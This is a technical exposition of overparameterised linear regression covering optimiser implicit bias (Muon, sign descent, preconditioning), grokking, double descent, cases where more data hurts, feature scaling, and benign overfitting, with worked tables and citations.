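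Muon, an optimiser now common in language-model training, replaces the gradient matrix with the nearest matrix whose non-zero singular values all equal 1. Qu and colleagues prove that an idealised Muon still reaches the pseudo-inverse fit when there is one training sample, and the reason extends to more samples. With several outputs, the gradient is Xᵀ times a matrix of errors, and Muon multiplies this on the right by another matrix. Each column of the update is still a weighted sum of training samples, so if Muon starts from zero and converges to an exact fit, that fit is X⁺Y. Ghane and colleagues prove convergence for a smoothed rule of this type but leave open whether Muon itself converges.

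*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) concludes that Muon's implicit bias in underdetermined regression differs from that of normalised gradients. The two results are compatible if each measurement involves the whole weight matrix, as in matrix sensing, because the orthogonalised gradient then need not be a sum of measurements. In practice, standard Muon set-ups use Adam for a language model's output layer, so the read-out of a "Muon-trained" network may not have the minimum-norm fit.

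The table compares the results for the sample (3, 1) with target 1.

| Update rule and start | Exact fit reached | Quantity it minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.1) | length |
| Gradient descent from (1, 0) | (0.4, −0.2) | distance from the start |
| Idealised Muon from (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.1) | length |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | largest absolute weight |
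| Preconditioned descent from (0, 0), D = diag(9, 1) | (0.167, 0.5) | 9w₁² + w₂² |
| Multiplicative updates from (1, 1) | (0.154, 0.537) | Bregman divergence from the start |
| Multiplicative updates from (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶) | (0.333, 0.000) | approximately the sum of the weights |

### Whether any rule is best

No rule is best for every target. When targets are noiseless, any exact fit could be the true weight vector, and a rule that selects it has zero test error. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated in new data, with mean zero and variance 1, so that the test error is the squared distance between the fitted and true weights. If the true weights are (1/3, 0), multiplicative updates from a tiny start have almost no error, gradient descent from zero has an error of 0.011, and sign descent has an error of 0.069. If the true weights are (0.25, 0.25), sign descent has no error, gradient descent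 has an error of 0.025, and the multiplicative updates have an error of 0.069.

There is a best rule once we specify which true weights are likely. Suppose that all directions are equally likely and the targets are noiseless. The training data then fix the row-space part of the true weights, and any possible null-space part is as likely as its negative. Guessing zero for the null-space part therefore gives the smallest expected squared error, and this guess is the minimum-norm fit. If the weights are instead independent Gaussians with mean zero and different known variances cⱼ, the best exact fit minimises Σwⱼ²/cⱼ, and preconditioned descent reaches it with D = diag(1/cⱼ). *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) poses a question in its title whose answer, at least in this noiseless case, depends on whether the preconditioner suits the true weights.

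In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) calculate the test error of a more general class of exact fits, those that minimise a convex function of the weights. They assume Gaussian features, which may be correlated, and derive a lower bound on this error. They also find the convex function that attains the bound, under conditions on the distribution of the true weights. That distribution is unknown in practice, so choosing an optimiser means making a guess about it.

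### Test error that falls after training error reaches zero

In some training runs, test error stays high long after training error has nearly reached zero, and then drops. Researchers call this *grokking*. They first used the name for neural networks that learned modular arithmetic, but a linear model can show the same behavior.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that test error can fall long after training error for gradient descent with weight decay, random starting weights and noiseless targets. The row-space part of the weights converges quickly because the data act on it. The null-space part keeps the test error high because it shrinks only by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the step size and λ is the weight-decay strength. The delay grows in proportion to 1/λ, so a small enough λ makes it arbitrarily long. It grows only logarithmically with the size of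 the starting weights.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used 100 samples, 1,000 Gaussian features and ηλ = 10⁻⁴. With these settings, their formulas imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Dividing λ by ten raises the bound for the test error to about 120,000 steps and leaves the bound for the training error unchanged. The measured times followed the predicted trends closely.

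Passing the test-error threshold is weak evidence of learning in these experiments. The true weights have length 1 and each feature has variance 1/1000, so a model that always predicts zero would have a test error of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. The late improvement comes mostly from the model losing its random starting weights. A run that starts from zero has no null-space part to lose, so it shows no delay of this kind. The proof doesn't cover noisy targets, although Xu and colleagues observed grokking with them.

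Muscarnera and colleagues propose a faster way to remove the null-space part of the weights. They first train to an exact fit, then add weight decay and momentum of β = 1 − 2√(ηλ), the value at which the null-space part decays fastest without oscillating. The number of steps then scales with 1/√(ηλ) instead of 1/(ηλ), or about 100 instead of 10,000 for ηλ = 10⁻⁴. This may help with neural networks, where no formula gives the minimum-norm exact fit. For a linear read-out, computing X⁺Xw removes the null-space part in one step.

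Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, study how much test error improves during the last small reduction in training error. They consider fits that minimise ‖Xw − y‖ plus a penalty on some norm of w, and gradually weaken the penalty until the fit is exact. For the Euclidean norm and Gaussian features, the last step to an exact fit does not improve test error when the targets are noiseless, and raises it when they are noisy. Late improvement in ridge regression must therefore have another cause, and Kur and colleagues attribute the delay in Xu and colleagues' model to the slow decay of the starting weights.

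The result changes if only a few true weights are non-zero and the norm is closer to the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute weights. When p is much larger than n, exact fits for norms between ℓ1 and Euclidean can then predict better than nearly exact ones. The gain is larger for norms closer to ℓ1 and for sparser true weights. For the ℓ1 norm itself, with noiseless targets and a critical number of samples, the test error falls infinitely faster than the training error just before the fit becomes exact. With noisy targets, the exact ℓ1 fit instead predicts worse than a nearly exact one. If the true weights are Gaussian rather than sparse, exact fitting hurts for every norm from ℓ1 up to, but not including, the Euclidean norm.

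These theorems concern the strength of a penalty, not the length of training, so Kur and colleagues tested whether the pattern carries over to training by running gradient descent on diagonal linear networks with 2,000 samples and 10,000 features. In such a network, each weight of the linear model is a difference of two products of trained numbers. Small starting values favour fits with a small ℓ1 norm, much as with multiplicative updates, while large ones favour fits with a small Euclidean norm. The late gain in test error was larger for small starting values and sparse targets, as the theory predicts.

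## Predicting test error at the interpolation threshold and beyond it

The test error of the minimum-norm fit has an exact formula when the features are independent and Gaussian. Few real data sets have such features, but the formula produces both the peak at the interpolation threshold and the second descent. Each part of the curve comes from a term that is easy to interpret.

Suppose the entries of X are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1. The targets are y = Xw* + ε, where w* holds the true weights and ε holds independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The signal strength r² is the squared length of w*. The excess error of a fit with weights w is the expected squared difference between its prediction and the noiseless target, which equals ‖w − w*‖² for these features. The test error is the excess error plus the irreducible noise σ². A model that always predicts zero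 has an excess error of r², so any fit with a larger excess error predicts worse than that model.

### Missed signal and fitted noise

For p > n, putting the targets into the pseudo-inverse formula gives

X⁺y − w* = X⁺ε − (w* − X⁺Xw*).

The vector w* − X⁺Xw* is the null-space part of the true weights, which cannot be learned from the training data. The vector X⁺ε is the change in the fitted weights caused by noise, and it lies in the row space of X. These vectors are perpendicular, so the excess error is the sum of their squared lengths.

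The bias is the squared length of the part of w* that lies in the null space. The Gaussian features are distributed equally in all directions, so the row space is a random n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional weight space. On average it contains a fraction n/p of r², the squared length of w*, which leaves a bias of r²(1 − n/p).

The fitted noise is the squared length of X⁺ε. Its average over the noise is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of K⁻¹. Entry i on that diagonal is 1 divided by the squared distance from sample i to the subspace that the other n − 1 samples span. Sample i has p − n + 1 directions outside that subspace, so the squared distance is a sum of p − n + 1 squared Gaussian numbers. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has the average 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3, and an infinite average if k is 1 or 2. Adding up the n entries gives a variance of σ²n/(p −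 n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2. The expected excess error is therefore

r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1).

*Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) proves this as part of a more general result. For p ≤ n − 2, the row space is the whole weight space, so the fit misses no signal, and the same calculation with XᵀX in place of K gives σ²p/(n − p − 1). At p = n − 1, n and n + 1, the expected error is infinite.

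A particular training set can give a finite error even when the average over training sets is infinite. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) calculates how often extreme errors occur. For fixed n and p, the probability that the excess error is above a large value x shrinks roughly as x to the power −(|p − n| + 1)/2. At p = n this power is −1/2, so errors that are a hundred times larger are only ten times rarer. The paper's simulations gave powers of −0.495 at p = n and −1.014 at |p − n| = 1, where the theory predicts −1. When |p − n| is 2 or 3, the average is finite but the variance between training sets is still infinite. The mean of a few dozen runs in this region depends mostly on the run with the largest error, so a plot of the median is easier to reproduce.

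Zhu and Lu point out that the row-space part of the error is X⁺ε for every exact fit. A different exact fit may happen to miss less of the signal, but it can't reduce this part of the error, which comes from fitting the noise.

### Why the error peaks at the threshold and then falls

The sum of the diagonal entries of K⁻¹ also equals 1/s₁² + … + 1/sₙ², where the sₖ are the singular values of X. The pseudo-inverse divides the noise along each uₖ by sₖ, so one very small singular value can dominate the sum. The two near-duplicate samples from the earlier sections, with their exact fit of about (−667, 2000), are an example with p = n = 2.

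As features are added to a fixed training set, the smallest non-zero singular value of X falls until p = n and rises afterwards. While p is below n, this value is the smallest change in the training predictions that a weight change of length 1 can cause. A new feature allows more weight changes, which can only lower the minimum. Once p has reached n, the smallest singular value is the length of the shortest vector Xᵀa, where a has n coefficients and length 1. A new feature adds a coordinate to each of these vectors, which can only lengthen them. This holds for any features, Gaussian or not, as long as adding one does not rescale the others.

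For large Gaussian matrices with p > n, the square of the smallest singular value is close to (√p − √n)². The table uses this approximation and the exact averages for n = 100.

| p | Smallest squared singular value | Fitted noise | Missed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.24 | 11.1σ² | 0.09r² |
| 150 | 5.1 | 2.04σ² | 0.33r² |
| 200 | 17 | 1.01σ² | 0.50r² |
| 400 | 100 | 0.33σ² | 0.75r² |
| 1,000 | 468 | 0.11σ² | 0.90r² |

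When p is far above n, the samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and each has squared length about p. The fit can then match the noise in one target by changing many weights slightly, and the effects of these changes mostly cancel on a new input. The model still reproduces every noisy target, but the noise barely affects predictions elsewhere. Nikolaou reaches a similar conclusion using information theory. On both synthetic and real data, the amount of label noise expressed in the predictions peaks together with the test error, unlike the amount stored.

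Small singular values don't magnify the signal, because along each vₖ the training data multiply the true weight by sₖ and the pseudo-inverse divides it by sₖ. A model's test error therefore has no peak if its targets are noiseless and it is fully specified, meaning that it includes every feature the targets depend on. Its excess error is zero up to p = n and r²(1 − n/p) beyond, which only increases with p, so there is no second descent.

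### Three conditions for a peak

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues carried this account over to real data without assuming a distribution. Let w* now stand for the linear weights with the lowest test error, and let e hold the errors that these weights make on the training targets. At a new input x, the fit's prediction differs from that of w* by

Σ (1/sₖ)(x·vₖ)(uₖ·e) − x·(w* − X⁺Xw*).

The sum is the same on both sides of the threshold, and the last term is zero when p < n and the features are linearly independent. Three numbers multiply in each term of the sum, so a peak requires three conditions at once:

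- X has a small but non-zero singular value sₖ.
- The errors e have a sizeable component along uₖ, so the fit gets the weight along vₖ wrong.
- New inputs have a sizeable component along vₖ, so the wrong weight affects predictions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the conditions on a synthetic data set and three public ones: California Housing, Diabetes and the World Health Organization's Life Expectancy data. They kept the features fixed and varied the number of training samples. Test error spiked at n = p in all four data sets. They then repeated the experiment with one condition disabled at a time. They removed small singular values by setting those below a cut-off to zero. They kept new inputs away from the poorly covered directions by projecting the test inputs onto the leading directions. They eliminated the errors e by fitting a linear model to the entire data set and replacing every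 target with that model's prediction.

The 2023 tutorial reports that each of the three changes prevents the peak. *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, by Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues, describes the same experiments more cautiously, saying that each change "partially or wholly" prevents it. Cutting off singular values or projecting the test inputs shrinks or removes the peak, while replacing the targets removes it completely. The algebra already proves that the peak needs all three factors, so the experiments mainly show that these factors occur together in ordinary tables of data. Only the cut-off is a possible remedy, since the other two changes alter the data.

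A curved relationship or a missing feature leaves errors e that no linear model can remove, and these produce a peak in test error even when the targets contain no noise. Schaeffer and colleagues altered the training targets to move e towards the uₖ with the smallest singular values. This raised the test error by a factor of 10 to 1,000 and left the training error unchanged.

The three conditions predict a peak but not low error after it. On the Life Expectancy data, the error stayed high in the overparameterised range, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to missed signal. The peak also does not have to be exactly at p = n. Li and Sonthalia (2024), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, give two examples with a peak below the threshold. They suggest that its position depends on the eigenvectors of the sample covariance as well as its eigenvalues.

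### How far the second descent goes

As p grows past n, the fitted noise falls and the missed signal rises. Hastie and colleagues calculate the outcome when n and p are both large. With γ = p/n, the excess error tends to

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1,

and to σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1. Their proof doesn't need Gaussian features. It only requires independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and no extremely heavy tails. The table shows the case r² = 5σ², with all quantities in units of σ².

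| p/n | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error | Squared weight length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.23 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 3.83 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

The fit is worse than predicting zero until p/n reaches 1.25. Its error is lowest near p/n = 1.81, at about 3.47σ², and then rises back towards 5σ², the error of predicting zero. The weight vector keeps getting shorter as p/n grows, but past the minimum this increases the error because the fit loses signal faster than it loses noise. Short weights therefore don't guarantee good predictions, even among minimum-norm fits.

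Let S = r²/σ² be the signal-to-noise ratio. If S is greater than 1, the excess error past the threshold is lowest at p/n = √S/(√S − 1), where it equals σ²(2√S − 1). If S is 1 or less, the excess error keeps falling as p/n grows but stays above r², the excess error of predicting zero, so no overparameterised fit of this kind does better than predicting zero.

The second descent also reaches a higher minimum error here than the classical side, where a model with half as many features as samples has an excess error of only σ². But this comparison is less informative than it looks, because the formula assumes that the model is fully specified at every p, with the same total signal r². Models with p = n/2 and p = 2n are therefore fitted to different problems, and the smaller model omits no relevant features. When someone adds features to a model of one fixed data set, however, the features not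 yet included also affect the targets.

The large-size formula is accurate for moderate samples unless p is too close to n. With n = 40, p = 72 and r² = 5σ², the exact excess error is 3.51σ² and the formula gives 3.47σ². At p = 42, the exact error from fitting noise is 40σ², twice the value the formula gives.

Features that are correlated or differ in variance can change the shape of the test-error curve and make exact results for finite sizes harder to obtain. *Exact expressions for double descent and implicit regularization via surrogate random design* (Dereziński, Liang and Mahoney) derives such results by replacing the independent samples with a surrogate design. This design makes sets of samples that point in different directions more likely, and it contains n samples only on average. In simulations with 100 Gaussian features, its formulas closely match the error for independent samples,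 and the two agree in the large-size limit away from the threshold. They disagree at p = n, where, for independent features of variance 1, the surrogate formula gives a finite error of pσ², but the average error for independent Gaussian samples is infinite.

Dereziński and colleagues also prove that the surrogate's minimum-norm fit, averaged over training sets, equals a ridge fit to unlimited data. For independent features of variance 1, this average is (n/p)w*. With twice as many features as samples, the fitted weights therefore average half the true weights, even though the fit has no explicit penalty.

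### Adding weak features at random

Belkin and colleagues model the effect of adding features to a fit while the underlying problem stays fixed. The target depends on D independent Gaussian features, and the fit uses p of them, chosen at random. The features are "weak", meaning that none matters enough to justify choosing it over the others. On average, the omitted features carry a fraction 1 − p/D of the signal.

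Omitted features raise the error twice. The fit can't predict their contribution to a new target, which costs r²(1 − p/D). Their contribution to the training targets is also unrelated to the included features, so the fit treats it as noise. The effective noise variance is therefore σ² + r²(1 − p/D), and for p ≥ n + 2 the excess error is the sum of three terms:

- omitted signal, r²(1 − p/D);
- missed signal, r²(p − n)/D, the part of the included signal that lies in the null space;
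- fitted noise, [σ² + r²(1 − p/D)] · n/(p − n − 1).

For p ≤ n − 2, the missed signal is zero and the last factor of the fitted noise is p/(n − p − 1).

The table gives the values for n = 40, D = 100, r² = 1 and σ = 0. Because σ = 0, all the fitted noise comes from omitted features.

| p | Omitted signal | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
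| 38 | 0.62 | 0 | 23.56 | 24.18 |
| 42 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 23.20 | 23.80 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.44 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Between p = 20 and p = 38, the omitted signal falls from 0.80 to 0.62, but the average sum of 1/sₖ², which multiplies it in the fitted noise, rises from about 1 to 38. The peak comes entirely from this rise.

Past the threshold, the omitted and missed signal add up to 0.60. Each new feature reduces the omitted signal and, on average, increases the missed signal by the same amount, because 40 samples can determine the weights along only 40 of the 100 directions in the full weight space, however many features the model includes. The second descent therefore comes entirely from the fitted noise, which falls because the singular values grow and there is less omitted signal to fit as noise. At p = 100 the model is fully specified,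 the fitted noise is zero and only the missed signal remains.

In this example, the excess error is lowest at the end of the second descent, with all 100 features. It is 1 with no features and rises from there to the peak. There is no first descent because each early feature adds more error from fitting noise than it removes by reducing the omitted signal. Belkin and colleagues show that using all D features is best whenever r²/σ² is above D/(D − n − 1), which is about 1.7 here. With σ² = 1, the ratio is below this threshold, and using all 100 features gives an excess error of 1.28, compared with 1 for predicting zero.

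The same paper proves that a peak and a second descent also occur in a noiseless model that uses random subsets of Fourier waves as features, so the pattern is not limited to Gaussian features.

### When the modeller knows which features matter

The result changes if the most useful features are added first. Belkin and colleagues consider true weights whose squares fall off as 1/j², with noise variance 0.04 and the same n, D and r². They add the features in order of decreasing weight and call this order "prescient", since it requires knowing the true weights in advance.

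When features are added in the informed order, the formula gives a minimum test error of 0.12 at p = 14, including the irreducible 0.04. The error peaks at the threshold, falls to 0.44 at p = 53 and climbs to 0.67, more than five times the minimum, at p = 100. The second descent still happens in this order, but it isn't worth pursuing because its lowest error is well above 0.12. Random order also ends at 0.67, because both orders end with the same full model, but in random order this is the lowest error on the curve.

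This agrees with older advice from Breiman and Freedman (1983), who concluded in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* that the best number of variables is a small fraction of the number of data points. They used the same Gaussian model and derived the error formula for p ≤ n, which Belkin and colleagues extended past the threshold. An analysis that stops at p = n can't show a second descent, but it omits nothing useful when the features are well ordered.

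Most feature sets fall between these two orders. Hastie and colleagues model these cases by letting the omitted share of the signal shrink as (1 + p/n)⁻ᵃ, where a larger a means that the first features capture more of the signal. With r² = 5σ², their formula for large n and p gives the following minimum excess errors, in units of σ². For comparison, predicting zero has an excess error of 5.

| a | Lowest excess error for p < n | Lowest excess error for p > n |
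|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00, with no features | 4.62, at p/n ≈ 5.3 |
| 2 | 4.59, at p/n ≈ 0.21 | 4.09, at p/n ≈ 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.22, at p/n ≈ 0.41 | 3.52, at p/n ≈ 1.9 |

The overparameterised fit has lower test error than the underparameterised fit when the signal is spread thinly across many features, but it then improves only slightly on predicting zero. It has higher test error when a few features capture most of the signal. In every case, the error past the threshold eventually rises again, because adding features keeps increasing the part of the signal that the fit misses, even after the model includes nearly all the relevant ones. These formulas assume that all features are independent, and the fit can do better on real features that repeat the same underlying information.

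To predict test error with any of these formulas, the modeller needs values for r² and σ². The variance of the targets gives only their sum, so the noise must be estimated separately, for example from repeated measurements. Whether the error in the second descent falls below the classical minimum also depends on how quickly the features capture the signal, which the modeller can't determine from the number of features or samples. The formulas are therefore more useful for explaining a measured curve, or for deciding which model sizes to try, than for replacing a test set.

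### When more samples raise the error

The error depends on how close p is to n, so a model of fixed size can get worse as its training set grows. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) studies this with 1,000 Gaussian features, r² = 1 and σ = 0.1. The exact formula gives the following excess errors.

| Training samples | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
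| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1,054 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Between 900 and about 1,054 samples, the model's test error is higher than it was at 900. Below the interpolation threshold, each new sample reveals one more direction of the weight space, which reduces the missed signal by the same amount each time, r²/p, or 0.001 here. It also increases the fitted noise, and the increase is larger when less of the new sample lies outside the span of the earlier ones. At 990 samples, the next one adds about 0.14 to the fitted noise, 140 times the reduction in missed signal.

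Nakkiran traces this cost to the part of the new sample that lies outside the current row space. Adding a sample x raises the sum of 1/sₖ² by

(1 + ‖(Xᵀ)⁺x‖²)/‖x⊥‖²,

where x⊥ is that outside part. Its average squared length is p − n. With 500 samples, half of a typical new sample lies outside the row space. With 990, only a hundredth does, and the fit has to use this small remainder to match the whole of the new target, including its noise.

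An extreme example shows how much damage one sample can do. Suppose the first p − 1 samples lie along different coordinate axes and all have length p, so every non-zero singular value is p. Adding a Gaussian sample reduces the smallest non-zero singular value to at most the size of that sample's coordinate along the remaining axis, which is typically below 1. The new sample has length about √p, but almost all of it lies in directions the others already cover.

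In the large-size formula, extra samples start to increase test error when n exceeds p(1 − σ/r). With p = 1000, σ = 0.1 and r = 1, this happens at 900 samples. When the noise is as strong as the signal, extra samples increase the error from the start, because the minimum-norm fit can at best approach the error of predicting zero. If σ = 0 and the model is fully specified, the average error falls steadily to zero at n = p and stays there. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error, not just its average, so confidence intervals for two sample sizes can confirm that the larger sample gives a higher error.

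Nakkiran describes the effect as a trade-off in which bias falls and variance rises with more data. Because he also averages over fresh draws of X, his bias at n = p/2 is 0.25r² instead of 0.5r², but the total error is the same.

The harm comes from the unpenalised fit, and the extra samples still contain useful information. Someone with 990 samples and 1,000 such features could lower the excess error from 1.11 to 0.19 by discarding 90 samples at random. A suitable ridge penalty also removes the peak while keeping all the data.

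## Choosing and scaling features so that fitted noise does little harm

When all features have the same variance, the minimum-norm fit loses signal as it spreads out noise. With a signal of r² = 5σ², its excess error past the threshold never falls below 3.47σ². Features with unequal variances can reduce this to about 0.13σ², even though the fit matches every noisy target. A modeller can create unequal variances by changing the units of some features, and the units determine which exact fit has the smallest norm.

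### Why units matter past the threshold

The minimum-norm fit to the sample (3, 1) with target 1 is (0.3, 0.1), so the first feature supplies 90% of the prediction. If the second feature is a length and is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, the sample becomes (3, 10) and the fit becomes (3, 10)/109, or about (0.028, 0.092). The second weight is now 0.917 per centimetre, and the second feature supplies 92% of the prediction. For a new input whose features are 0 and 1 cm, the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.917, although only the unit has changed.

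In general, multiply each feature j by a positive number cⱼ and let w̃ⱼ be its weight after scaling. The feature then contributes w̃ⱼcⱼxⱼ to the prediction, which is what a weight of wⱼ = cⱼw̃ⱼ on the original feature would contribute. Minimising the sum of w̃ⱼ² therefore gives the same predictions as keeping the original features and minimising

w₁²/c₁² + w₂²/c₂² + … + wₚ²/cₚ²

over all exact fits. With C the diagonal matrix of scales, the solution is w = C²Xᵀ(XC²Xᵀ)⁻¹y. A scale of 10 makes weight on a feature 100 times cheaper, which is why almost all of it moved to the second feature. Preconditioned gradient descent with D = C⁻² reaches the same fit.

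Below the threshold, least-squares predictions do not depend on the features' units, so people used to ordinary regression may never have had to think about units. Past the threshold, rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged only if every feature is multiplied by the same factor. Even the routine step of standardising every feature to variance 1 is therefore a modelling decision, because it makes weights of equal size contribute equal variance to the predictions, whichever features they are on.

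### How scaling divides signal and noise

In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) work through a case in which the effect of scaling can be calculated exactly. The inputs are n evenly spaced points on the interval from 0 to 1, and the features are p complex waves with whole-number frequencies from 0 to p − 1. Waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of n take identical values at all the training points, and are called aliases in signal processing. If p is a multiple of n, the waves form n groups of p/n aliases each.

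Suppose the target is a single wave with weight 1. The minimum-norm fit divides this weight among the waves in its group in proportion to their squared scales cⱼ². Some of the weight therefore "bleeds" from the true wave into its aliases, the other waves in the group, which match it at the training points but not elsewhere. With n = 100, p = 1,000 and equal scales, each of the ten waves in the group gets a weight of 0.1. The excess error is then 0.90, the sum of 0.9² for the missing part of the true wave and 9 × 0.1² for the aliases.

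The same division makes noise less harmful. Noise in the targets puts an average squared weight of σ²/n on each group, and splitting the weight evenly among ten waves reduces the noise's effect on squared error at new inputs tenfold. Summed over the n groups, the fitted noise therefore adds 0.10σ² to the test error instead of σ².

If we leave the ten lowest frequencies at scale 1 and multiply all other waves by 0.1, a true wave among those ten keeps 1/1.09, or 92%, of its weight, and the signal error falls from 0.90 to 0.008. The ten groups containing these waves now pass most of their noise on to new inputs, which adds 0.084σ² to the test error. The other 90 groups still spread their noise evenly and add 0.090σ². The total error from fitted noise rises only from 0.10σ² to 0.17σ².

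The arrangement works because the favoured waves are few compared with n, the rest are numerous and similar in scale, and the signal lies in the favoured ones. Muthukumar and colleagues fit 500 samples of a step function with 11,000 waves. A strong preference for low frequencies gives a close approximation, while weaker preferences lose signal. They compare the scales to a prior belief, which has to favour the right features before one sees any training data.

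### Effective ranks and benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, extend this trade-off to much more general features. Overfitting is "benign" in their sense if an exact fit to noisy data predicts almost as well as the true weights. They describe the features by their variances μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … along the perpendicular directions in which they are uncorrelated, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Setting aside the k strongest directions, they define two effective ranks for the rest:

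rₖ = (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …) / μₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …)² / (μₖ₊₁² + μₖ₊₂² + …)

Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions when the remaining variances are all equal, and are much smaller when a few of those variances dominate. Rₖ always lies between rₖ and rₖ².

The rank rₖ determines where the strong directions end. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. Beyond that point, no remaining direction stands out enough for n samples to estimate it. If k* is below a certain fixed fraction of n, the excess error caused by noise is, up to constant factors,

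σ²(k*/n + n/Rₖ*).

The first term is roughly the error ordinary least squares would have when estimating k* weights from n samples. The second is the error from noise that the fit spreads over the weak directions, which is small if Rₖ* is much larger than n. If k* is above that fraction of n, the expected excess error is at least a fixed fraction of σ², however large n is.

The theorem assumes that the linear model is correct and that the noise has a variance of at least σ² at every input. Neither the noise nor the features may have much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The features must also be independent, not just uncorrelated, when expressed along the directions above. Powers or sine waves of a single input aren't independent, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

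### A worked example with ten strong directions

Suppose there are n = 100 samples, ten directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001. The weak directions have a total variance of 10. For k below 10, the largest remaining variance is 1 and rₖ is at most 20, well below n. At k = 10, both ranks jump to 10,000. So k* is 10, and the noise adds on the order of σ²(10/100 + 100/10,000) = 0.11σ² to the test error.

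The matrix K of inner products is the sum of a part from the strong directions and a part from the weak ones. In the weak part, each diagonal entry is about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, while the other entries are typically about 0.1 because products of unrelated numbers mostly cancel. The eigenvalues of the weak part lie between about 8 and 12, so it is close to 10 times the identity matrix. A ridge penalty of 10 would add exactly 10 times the identity to K, so the weak directions act much like that penalty, even though the fit has no explicit one. Along a strong direction, the squared feature values of 100 samples add up to about 100, so the fit keeps about 100/(100 + 10), or 91%, of the signal.

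Muthukumar and colleagues describe a ridge fit with penalty λ as a minimum-norm exact fit with n extra features, one for each sample. Each extra feature equals √λ on its own sample and zero on every other input, including all new ones. The weak directions act like these extra features, except that they aren't quite zero on new inputs, which adds about 0.01σ² to the test error here.

The next table gives results for different variances of the weak directions. The calculations assume that the signal lies entirely in the strong directions, that the strong directions are evenly sampled, and that the weak part of K is an exact multiple of the identity.

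| Variance of each weak direction | Implied ridge penalty | Strong signal kept | Error from signal | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.99r² | 0.010σ² |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9% | 0.83r² | 0.011σ² |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50% | 0.25r² | 0.034σ² |
| 0.001 | 10 | 91% | 0.008r² | 0.092σ² |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 99% | 0.0001r² | 0.107σ² |

With r² = 5σ², the total excess error falls from 4.96σ² in the top row to 0.13σ² at a variance of 0.001. Ordinary least squares on the ten strong directions alone would have an error of 0.11σ², so fitting all 100 noisy targets exactly adds only about 0.02σ², though it has no benefit. Shrinking the weak directions further makes the two fits nearly identical, and eventually the solver's cut-off removes the weak directions altogether.

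These figures assume that the signal lies in the high-variance directions. In the row for variance 0.001, the fit keeps only about 1% of any signal in a weak direction, so scaling down a relevant feature is as damaging as leaving thousands of irrelevant features at full scale.

Sometimes the features produce a strong direction without any scaling. In another example from Muthukumar and colleagues, the target is the constant 1 plus noise, and each feature is also 1 plus its own independent noise of variance 0.01. The average of the features gets closer to the constant as p grows. Because the features share this constant, their average lies along a strong direction, and the fit keeps about 99.9% of the constant even with ten samples. The test error falls steadily past the threshold. In a contrasting example with 5,000 samples and independent features of equal variance, 500 of which matter,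 the error climbs back to that of predicting zero.

### How little harm an exact fit can do

Muthukumar and colleagues also prove a lower limit that applies to every exact fit, however it was selected. Let B be the feature matrix after rotating and rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In these units, the excess error is the squared length of the difference u between the fitted and true weights. An exact fit has to satisfy Bu = ε, where ε is the noise in the training targets, and the shortest such u has squared length

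εᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹ε.

For Gaussian features this averages σ²n/(p − n − 1), the noise term from the equal-variance formula, whatever the original scales were. Scaling therefore can't reduce the error from noise below this limit, which is 0.010σ² in the worked example. Scaling can preserve more of the signal, but doing so adds some error from noise. Reaching the limit exactly would require knowing the true weights.

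What happens as n grows depends on how p and the variances grow with it. There are three possible outcomes, often called benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting:

- **Vanishing harm.** The excess error goes to zero. For Gaussian features, this requires p to grow faster than n, for example as n². The variances must also have the right pattern.
- **Bounded harm.** The excess error settles at a fixed multiple of σ². If p is always 10n, every exact fit on Gaussian features keeps an error of at least about σ²/9.
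- **Exploding harm.** The excess error grows without limit. If p is always n + 10, the average error from noise is at least σ²n/9.

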